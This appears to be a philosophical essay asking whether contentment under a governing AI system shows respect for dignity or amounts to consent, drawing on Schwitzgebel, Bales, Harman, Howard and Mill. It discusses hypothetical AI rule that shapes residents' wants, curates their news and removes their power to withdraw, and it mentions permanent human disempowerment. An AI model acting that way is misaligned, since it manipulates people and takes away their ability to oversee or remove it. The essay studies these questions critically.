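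On this account, people's attitudes matter, but contentment is the wrong one to measure. Suppose two satisfied residents never go to the forum. One says, "I'd have every right to be heard, but I'd rather be in the garden." The other says, "Who am I to tell the system how to run the town?" Only the second sounds servile, but a satisfaction survey would record the same answer from both. Researchers could tell them apart by asking what they think they are owed, for example whether the system would wrong them by giving their flat to someone else without a reason.

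Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* explains why the deferential wife is a hard case for other theories. We can suppose that her husband has no power to coerce her, so she isn't dominated in Pettit's sense. Her deference need not be alien to her either. She may have reflected on it and found that it expresses her deepest values, which she learned the way everybody learns theirs.

Garnett's solution defines deference as treating someone else's wishes as weighty reasons for acting, whatever the wishes are for. The wife may have chosen her life with full autonomy, but she has less autonomy within it because someone else's wishes decide what happens. Garnett calls such lives "ghost-written".

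A resident who follows the system's medical advice because it is usually right is trusting an expert, which Garnett distinguishes from deference. She would be deferring if she took up pottery because the system wanted her to, and would have taken up bowls just as readily if it had wanted that instead. A person can also be dominated without being deferential, like a prisoner who writes a furious letter to the governor every week.

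If the second resident is servile, she may not be at fault, since philosophers disagree about how far the wife is responsible for her own servility. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two standard excuses for servile people, and argues that their circumstances can justify their behaviour if it amounts to a protest against being degraded. Stark (2020), in *Self-respect*, notes that oppression can weaken people's sense of being equal to others, and that the political philosopher John Rawls thought a just society must provide the social bases of self-respect to all its citizens. Children who grow up in a town where nobody's objection has ever changed anything have little reason to think they are entitled to object.

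### Feeling respected

Many people who talk about dignity mean feeling respected. In this sense, a nursing home respects its residents' dignity if they don't feel belittled there, and their sincere reports of feeling respected are close to proof that it does.

Even then, contentment isn't quite the right measure of respect. Someone can be satisfied with their life and still feel belittled every time they visit the clinic, so researchers would need to ask about respect directly. The reports might also stay high as treatment got worse, if people take harsh treatment from a machine less personally, as the Minecraft players seemed to.

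The main objection is that people can feel respected when they aren't. A man whose colleagues mock him in a language he doesn't speak may feel respected. A surgeon who jokes about an anaesthetised patient's body disrespects the patient, even though the patient feels nothing. AI systems can also be polite very easily, so if feeling respected were all that mattered, they could respect people's dignity just by being polite.

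In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, the robot Klara wonders whether other people's love is what makes each person special. Tasioulas objects that this theory is circular, because others' love could hardly give us value unless they already had value themselves. It would also leave people whom nobody loves without dignity. A theory that based dignity on a person's own feelings would similarly leave out anyone who had learned to expect contempt and no longer minded it.

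### Servants who love to serve

Klara is an "Artificial Friend" designed to care for a girl named Josie. At the end of the novel she stands in a junkyard, serenely looking back on her years of service. No choice made for her own sake could have made her happier. Unlike the people in the town, who are contented and looked after by an AI system, Klara is a contented AI who looks after people. Philosophers have asked whether her happiness would make that acceptable.

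*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that contentment would not show that dignity is respected. The argument concerns AI systems that matter morally as much as humans do, whether or not anyone ever builds one. Schwitzgebel thinks that the makers of Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, created a slave who could not even want to be free, and calls this "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity". An extreme version is the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends its own cuts to diners and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Its eagerness to be eaten makes the scene worse.

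Schwitzgebel argues that Klara and the cow don't adequately appreciate their own worth. To show that this is a defect, Schwitzgebel imagines someone looking in a mirror at a train full of passengers, all of whom deserve respect. It would be strange to recognise one of them as yourself and then decide that this passenger alone deserves none. Schwitzgebel also asks readers to imagine Klara changed just enough to recognise her worth, and to agree that this improves the world. But Schwitzgebel concedes that this only works on people who share the intuition, and that classical utilitarians probably won't, because a world of delighted AI servants contains a great deal of pleasure.

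A person can like a humble job without lacking self-respect. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, who has cleaned up in the student cafeteria at the University of California, Riverside since graduating there in the 1980s. He enjoys his part in the university, stops professors for short intellectual conversations, and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. On an ordinary day, Cam and Klara might feel equally content. But Cam would quit if the job turned bad, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because someone else wanted it, whereas Klara would give up anything for Josie.

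*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) considers a case even more favourable to the servants' makers, in which the servants are joyful, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because their makers chose their desires to make them useful and because all those desires derive from someone else's. For example, a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room.

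The second reason doesn't rule out every outside influence, since outside influences shape everybody's desires. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean wants Beth, a relaxed graduate student, to be more like the industrious Ann, and hypnotises Beth until the two have much the same outlook. Both may now love their work, but Ann's industriousness is her own in a way that Beth's isn't. Bales considers such an influence illegitimate because it shows no respect for the person's agency.

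Only some of this carries over to the town, because the residents' wishes don't derive from the system's. They want friends, films and warm rooms, and the system provides some of these things. In this respect they are closer to pets than to servants. Bales similarly says that breeding labradors to fetch doesn't raise the same objection, because labradors have plenty of desires of their own. Labradors are also less sophisticated than humans, so respecting their agency requires less.

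The point about Beth applies more directly. If the system shaped residents' wants to make them easier to manage, it did what the dean did, and their enjoyment doesn't undo that. If it brought up the town's children with their flourishing in mind and left them really free to reject what they had learned, Bales would probably not object on this ground.

Bales admits some doubt about the whole argument, because autonomy may matter only to creatures with a human psychology or culture. That would weaken the argument against making AI servants, but the argument would still apply to the town, where everyone concerned is human.

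The philosopher Steve Petersen (not the Petersen who criticized Sumner) has defended AI servitude. If a human can think it over and decide that washing dishes is a decent life, he sees no reason why someone couldn't design an AI to reach the same conclusion. People who agree with Petersen about Klara can consistently say that nothing is wrong in the town. But anyone who thinks her makers wronged her accepts that a person can be sincerely happy, have no complaint, and still be wronged.

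### Already powerless

The strongest objection to Pettit and Sparrow is that most people have always lived under powers they couldn't check. Peasants had no say over kings, and Millidge argues that the median person today has almost no influence on who governs them or how. Yet such people bring up children, keep their promises and live with self-respect, and few of them feel degraded. Telling them their lives have lacked dignity would be insulting. People also don't seem to find the idea of AI rule repugnant. Tasioulas cites a 2021 poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their parliamentarians with AI.

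This is a convincing argument that powerless people can have dignity, and a Kantian would agree. But the peasants' dignity did not show that the king was entitled to treat them as he did. They could have dignity and still have a legitimate grievance, whether or not they felt one.

The comparison with today's voters is weaker, because the town's residents can't remove the system even if they all agree, as voters can remove a government. The poll doesn't show that people would give up that power, since someone who wants AI parliamentarians may assume that voters could remove them.

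People do sometimes mind being under another's power. Sparrow points out that many women and many employees have been at the mercy of somebody who could make trouble for them at will, and know what it is like to keep guessing that person's wishes. But the people who had this power over them were mostly moody or cruel. A system that was never either might not make anyone feel this way, and then a critic of the town could not rely on the feeling.

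### A difference that nobody feels

A deeper objection starts with two towns that have the same flats, appointments and budgets for a hundred years. Residents of the first could vote to switch the system off, and would manage well enough without it, but they never hold the vote. Residents of the second have no such power. The same things happen in both towns, so a sceptic will say that the second town's supposed lack of dignity means nothing.

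Part of the answer is that the unused vote protects the first town if the system goes wrong. Like insurance on a house that never burns down, it may be worth having even if it is never used. The sceptic can remove this difference by stipulating that neither system could ever go wrong. The critic then has to say that the residents' standing matters in itself.

Something may matter without affecting anyone's experience. If you secretly read a friend's diary and she never finds out, most people would say that you have wronged her. But you have done something to her, whereas in the second town nobody does anything to anyone beyond holding a power that they never misuse. Here the sceptic's position seems to me at least as plausible as Sparrow's.

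The sceptic's example depends mostly on the stipulation that the system could never go wrong, though. Residents of a real town could not confirm this, so they would always have a reason to want the vote. They might also use it. Tasioulas argues that taking part in collective decisions affirms people's status as free and equal citizens, and that a good life consists largely in active engagement with worthwhile things. The example also requires that residents never bother to take part, since their lives would be different if they spent their evenings arguing about where to put the new scanner.

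### Better than drowning

Suppose developers could make AIs care about people roughly as a kind owner cares about a pet, but no more than that. People would be better off as happy pets than extinct. Many people today depend entirely on others, and their lives are worth living. Sparrow accepts that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but wants them to see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

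Someone can do wrong in bringing about an outcome even if it is better than the alternatives. For example, a captain might rescue twenty people from a sinking ship, feed them well, and keep them aboard for the rest of their lives. They are far better off than if they had drowned, and some come to love the sea. But the ship passes a harbour every week, and the captain wrongs them by never letting them off. If there were no harbour anywhere, keeping them aboard would wrong nobody. Their contentment is good evidence that the rescue was worth it, but it is no evidence of whether there was a harbour.

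The same distinction holds for people who would not otherwise have existed, such as children born in the town after the council closed. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child may be better off than if it had never existed, but Bales agrees with Kavka that the couple act wrongly. Schwitzgebel describes parents who give a child nine happy years and then kill it painlessly so they can spend the money on something else. Bales also gives a more ordinary example, in which a husband changes his wife's order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. She may be no worse off, but the decision was hers.

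Bales doesn't conclude that parents in repressive societies wrong their children by having them, because the parents don't intend the children to be servile and having children gives meaning to many people's lives. On this reasoning, parents in the town do nothing wrong by raising a family there, and if anyone wrongs the children, it is whoever keeps the council closed.

Even Schwitzgebel would allow creating one superintelligent servant with human-like moral standing if that were the only way to save humanity. In such an emergency, a developer could reasonably settle for an AI that kept people as pets. But the emergency excuses this only while it lasts, and it doesn't excuse developers who caused it.

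The main reason to expect an AI to be generous is that feeding and housing everyone might use almost none of its resources. If so, letting people overrule it about their clinics and schools would presumably use little too, which weakens its excuse for keeping them powerless. It might have good reasons to withhold some powers, since people with complete control could build a rival system, attack one another or make other disastrous choices. Those dangers would justify limits on what people could do with AI or weapons, but they wouldn't justify ignoring people's views on the budget.

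## Can contentment count as consent to AI rule?

The captain who rescues people and never lets them ashore would wrong nobody if they had all agreed to stay aboard. Likewise, much of the complaint on behalf of the town's residents would disappear if they had agreed to the system's rule. The argument from contentment comes close to assuming that they have, since their lack of objection is part of its evidence that their dignity is intact.

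### What consent requires

Consent releases someone else from a duty, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut a patient open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* summarises valid consent as sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, rules out agreements obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. People who consent to an arrangement that lasts for years also need to be able to withdraw, as a patient can stop a course of treatment halfway. So for adults to validly consent to AI rule, they would need accurate information, an acceptable alternative, freedom from manipulation and a way to change their minds.

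The town does badly on all four. Residents who think their forum affects the budget misunderstand what they would be agreeing to. The system may have shaped what they want, and nobody can replace it.

Whether residents had an acceptable alternative is harder to judge. The Embassy of Good Science's *Informed consent* notes that it can be hard to tell whether a choice is voluntary when there is no alternative, as when a dying patient joins an experiment that might save them. Most people would still accept the patient's consent, because the researchers didn't cause the illness. But a doctor who poisoned someone and then sold them the antidote couldn't use the buyer's agreement to justify the sale. Similarly, if the AI system closed the independent clinic, it can't treat residents' willingness to use its own clinic as consent.

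People can be content when none of these conditions holds, so contentment doesn't show that the conditions are met. Even if they were all met, contentment would not be consent. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, mentions a dispute over whether consent requires outward behaviour or only a mental attitude. If an attitude is enough, it must still be one of allowing something in particular. A resident's satisfaction with her flat doesn't show that she allows the system to close the library or read her letters.

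### Permission, approval and guesswork

People ordinarily give consent beforehand, but doctors sometimes rely on hypothetical consent, as when they operate on an unconscious stranger because she would presumably agree. This is reasonable while nobody can ask her, but not once she wakes up. Similarly, if you take a neighbour's car without asking, he has a complaint even if he would have lent it to you. An AI that manages a town and talks to its residents every day can ask for their consent, so it has no excuse for guessing what they would say.

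People can also approve of a result afterwards without approving of the decision that produced it. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) imagines a father who bets his child's small college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the father should never have done it. A resident may likewise be delighted with the clinic and still think that nobody should have closed the council without a vote, but a satisfaction survey records only the delight.

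Even if the child came to approve of the gamble, the father had no permission when he made it. Philosophers disagree about whether consent can be retrospective. Later approval may work more like forgiveness, which can end a quarrel without showing that no wrong was done.

### Being glad later

Someone could drop the claim about consent and argue that people's later gladness at least shows that the decision was right. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines arguments of this kind. Suppose you can't decide whether to finish a paper tonight or see a film. You realise that you will be glad tomorrow if you worked on the paper, so you conclude that you should, which seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way that she should have a baby now, since she will love the child and be glad that it exists, but that seems a bad reason not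 to wait.

Harman finds the girl's later gladness entirely reasonable, and doesn't think it has to come from love clouding her judgement. As a mother, she may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers things as they are because she loves the child she has.

The mistake must therefore lie in moving from the later preference to the earlier one. This move relies on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires, under which you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later and will be no worse placed to judge it then. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom you love, which changes over time, and at fourteen the girl doesn't yet love the child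 she would have.

A girl deciding whether to have a child now would be glad if she did, but she would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. Parfit suggested comparing how glad a person would be in each case. Harman gives an example in which this goes wrong. Mary has four children and is only just coping, and a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. She would be passionately glad of the fifth child if she had it, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't, so choosing whatever would make her gladder would lead her to have the child.

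Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence, because people are usually glad about a choice when it has turned out well. But it is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, come from love for particular people, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

### Twenty years after the takeover

Suppose the adults of the town accepted the system's rule when it took over from a failing council, and twenty years later nearly all of them are glad. They might have very different reasons:

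| What a resident says | What it shows about the decision |
|---|---|
| "Far fewer of us die of cancer." | Evidence that it was a good one, if true |
| "I met my husband here, and we wouldn't have our son." | Very little, because she is glad of the people she loves |
| "I can't imagine being someone who cared about council meetings." | Very little, because she can't identify with who she would have been |
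| "Towns that govern themselves have all collapsed." | Nothing, if the system selected the news that told her so |

All four people may be sincere, and only the last is mistaken about anything. But a survey of whether they were glad would count them all as supporting the takeover.

Over time, more of people's gladness will be of the kind that Harman discounts. After one year, they can judge little except the clinics and the heating. After twenty years, they have marriages, friends and children that they would not have had otherwise. People in the self-governing city have these too, and are just as glad of how things turned out there.

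Harman reports that Philip Pettit, whose view of domination Sparrow applied to AI, suggested that the examples might refute the principle only in cases that involve love. Harman replied that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe it in other cases. This reply seems too quick, since Harman agrees that gladness is usually a good guide. The resident who mentions cancer deaths may well be right, but her point bears on whether the takeover had good results, not on whether anyone was entitled to carry it out.

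### Children who were never asked

The children born after the council closed never agreed to AI rule, and staying is weak evidence that they consent to it. David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, available on Hume Texts Online. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Saying that the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume also thought that people born under an established government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth, and people can't have chosen an allegiance they believe was never up to them.

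Parents, however, make decisions for children all the time without their consent. Howard quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described this as a wager that the children will eventually see that their parents were right. Perhaps the town's children are part of such a wager, and their approval as adults shows that it succeeded.

Howard tests this idea with a story about an old French clown from the Fratellini family, who said on television that there were few good young clowns any more because parents had become squeamish. His own father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The son's gratitude does not make his father's act acceptable.

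Howard proposes asking how the child would feel under each option, and whether any of those feelings might just be adaptation. The old clown's approval is suspect because breaking his legs was meant to close off other lives, so he may have made the best of the one he had left.

| Decision | Feelings later if it is made | Feelings later if it isn't | What they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a paper tonight | Glad | Sorry | Finishing it |
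| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only by adapting | Glad | Leaving him alone |
| Giving a deaf baby a hearing implant | Glad | Glad | Neither |

Harman thinks deafness limits a life enough for parents to prefer a cochlear implant for their child. Howard thinks a mother can reasonably believe that her deaf son will have as wide a choice of worthwhile lives without the implant as with it, so she needn't regard his later gladness as adaptation. Howard adds that even if the child would be glad either way, the two options may not be equally good, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

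The case of the town's children depends on whether AI rule leaves them with fewer options. A defender could say that healthy, well-housed children have more options than children in a poor, self-governing town. A critic could answer that someone deliberately took away the chance of children under AI rule to govern themselves. Both may be right. Either way, children raised in the self-governing city would be glad too, and their gladness would be just as likely to come from their upbringing, so Howard's comparison doesn't favour AI rule.

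### Approval that the arrangement produced

We might go further and disregard the children's approval altogether because their upbringing caused it. Howard discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who gives a patient a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs. The patient then sincerely approves of both the beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her approval did nothing to justify the treatment.

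Howard thinks Rawls drew his conclusion too quickly, because everyone's values have causes, and a child may come to love the piano only because of lessons they dreaded. It matters whether people can defend a value with reasons other than the treatment that gave it to them. A young resident gives such a reason if she says that nobody in her class has ever gone hungry, but if she says that towns have to be run by a system, she is only repeating what she grew up with.

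In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered the claim that men's rule over women was unlike other kinds of rule because women accepted it. He replied that many did not, and that thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. He thought the others accepted it because of their upbringing. Most men, in his view, wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", so while other masters relied on fear, men had used the whole of education to teach girls that submission was their nature and their duty. Since a wife also depended on her husband for every pleasure, Mill thought it would be a miracle if girls had not grown up wanting above all to please men.

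Mill was willing to let custom and general opinion count against him "unless I can show that my judge has been tampered with". He thought general acceptance of men's rule over women would be some evidence for it if societies had also tried equality, compared the results and then chosen, but no society had tried equality. By this standard, the approval of the town's founding generation counts for more than their children's, because the founders remember the council.

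Unlike a tyrant who only wants taxes, a system that developers score on satisfaction needs willing subjects, as the husbands Mill described did, even if it has no wish to be loved. Bales recalls the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions as babies to hate flowers, because a love of nature would not keep the factories busy. The town's schools could shape children far less brutally. Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that even an ordinary education run by the state was a device for "moulding people to be exactly like one another", and wanted any state school to be one of many competing schools. The children's approval of the system would be stronger evidence of consent if they went to schools it didn't control.

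Harman's argument does not imply that we should tell these children, once they are grown, that their lives are a mistake, which would be unkind. Many deaf adults are glad that nobody cured them as babies, and some conclude that nobody should cure deaf babies now. Harman thinks their gladness is reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are, but that it has no bearing on whether to cure a baby whom deafness hasn't yet shaped. In the same way, the town's young adults can be right to value their lives, but that gives them no reason to bring up the next generation under the system.

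Mill also observed that people under a long-established power never begin by complaining about the power itself, only about how it treats them. The commoners whom Simon de Montfort summoned to Parliament in the thirteenth century asked for relief from arbitrary taxes and did not think of dismissing ministers. So if the children never object to being governed by a system but often complain that it moved them to another flat without asking, they may be closer to objecting to its rule than the survey suggests.

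### Promising never to change one's mind

Suppose instead that the town's adults had really consented, in a fair vote after a year of open debate, and had agreed that the decision could never be reversed. Mill discussed a similar agreement in *On Liberty*, noting that most civilised countries would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself as a slave. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that they find it desirable or at least bearable. But someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty. His position then no longer has "the presumption in its favour" that it would have if he chose to stay.

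Mill's reasoning explains why the same contentment can mean different things at different times. If residents could vote the system out every four years and never did, that would be fairly good evidence that it suited them. If they lost that vote, they might be just as content, but their staying under the system would no longer be evidence that it suited them.

Slavery differs from other irreversible choices, such as having a child or being sterilised, because it takes away the power to make later decisions in general. A sterilised man can still decide where to live, whom to marry and what to complain about. So Mill's argument against voluntary slavery does not void these other choices, which people generally accept as valid.

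Someone defending permanent AI rule can reply that free peoples already bind themselves. Constitutions put some matters beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, and voters often approve because, like Elster's couples when they marry, they don't trust their future moods. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. If free peoples may do that, it is hard to see why they may not also bind themselves to a wise and patient ruler.

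However, most constitutions leave people a way to reverse their decisions. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban with another in 1933. Germany's permanent clauses protect the power of later generations to govern themselves, whereas an irrevocable AI government would take that power away. The German constitution also lets the German people replace it. And the officials who enforce a constitution are human and can refuse to continue if it becomes intolerable.

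Residents could also lose the power to withdraw without anyone taking it from them. Mill admired the Americans of his day because any group of them, left without a government, could improvise one. He credited their habit of running their own affairs. After fifty years of leaving everything to the system, the town might still have the legal right to dismiss it but nobody who could run the boilers or draw up a budget.

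In some futures, nobody could undo the arrangement even if the AIs agreed to. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and expects AIs to take nearly all of them. People might keep far more if they waited a thousand years before building such AIs. The post also argues that a superintelligence could govern people without coercing them, since their bodies obey the laws of physics exactly and nobody thinks that physics overrides their will. Even so, most of the people who would go without the resources haven't been born, so nobody could ask for their consent.

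Sometimes refusing is also irreversible. If a much worse AI were about to seize power, turning down a protective one might be the last decision people ever made. Adults who understood this could validly agree to be bound for good, as people can agree to board a lifeboat that will never return to the ship, but only for themselves. Mill notes that the law doesn't hold people to engagements that violate the rights of third parties, and children are the clearest third parties here. A similar worry led Thomas Jefferson to suggest in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A town could likewise let each generation vote on whether to keep the system, as long as it also kept alive the skills to manage without it.

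### What the 92% can waive

Even if contentment counted as consent, only the 92% of residents who are content would have consented. Howard's account of deciding for others starts with whether a particular person could complain. If John is glad of his surprise party, it was an acceptable way to treat him, but his husband Paul, who had been planning to cook him dinner, may still have a complaint. Similarly, a satisfied resident can waive only her own complaint against the system. Mill wrote that a person should be free to do as he likes in his own concerns, but not in acting for another "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own ...".

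The 8% who are dissatisfied may not be the people who would refuse consent. If the town asked residents to authorise the system, the answers might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Would authorise | Would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 69% | 23% | 92% |
| Dissatisfied | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Total | 71% | 29% | 100% |

Here, 29 of every 100 people would refuse to consent to AI rule, even though 23 of those 29 like their flats and are satisfied with their lives. A few of the dissatisfied people would consent, because they are unhappy about a divorce or a bad back and have nothing against the system.

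A defender of the town can answer that no government has everyone's consent. If 8%, or even 29%, could veto an arrangement, nobody could govern, and the self-governing city, where 30% are dissatisfied, would be in a worse position than the town. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks government needs unanimous consent. Some decisions also have to be the same for everybody, since a town can't both build a boiler house and not build it.

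But people who lose a vote in the city keep their votes, so they can argue, wait for the new boiler house to break down, and try to win next time. If the town's majority hands over the power to decide, the minority loses the vote and also the chance to persuade the majority, which no longer has anything to decide. The 92% may give up their own say, but it is much harder to see how they could give up the minority's.

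Mill made a similar argument about jobs closed to women. Even if most women were unfit for some occupation, he wrote, shutting all of them out would be unjust to the exceptions and would deprive everyone else of the work those women could do. Women who were unfit or uninterested would mostly stay away without a law. Likewise, if 92% of the town's residents really don't want to sit on a council, there is no need to close it to keep them out. The system could leave it open, with a real budget and the power to overrule decisions that affect the members' own streets, and satisfied residents could choose not to take part.
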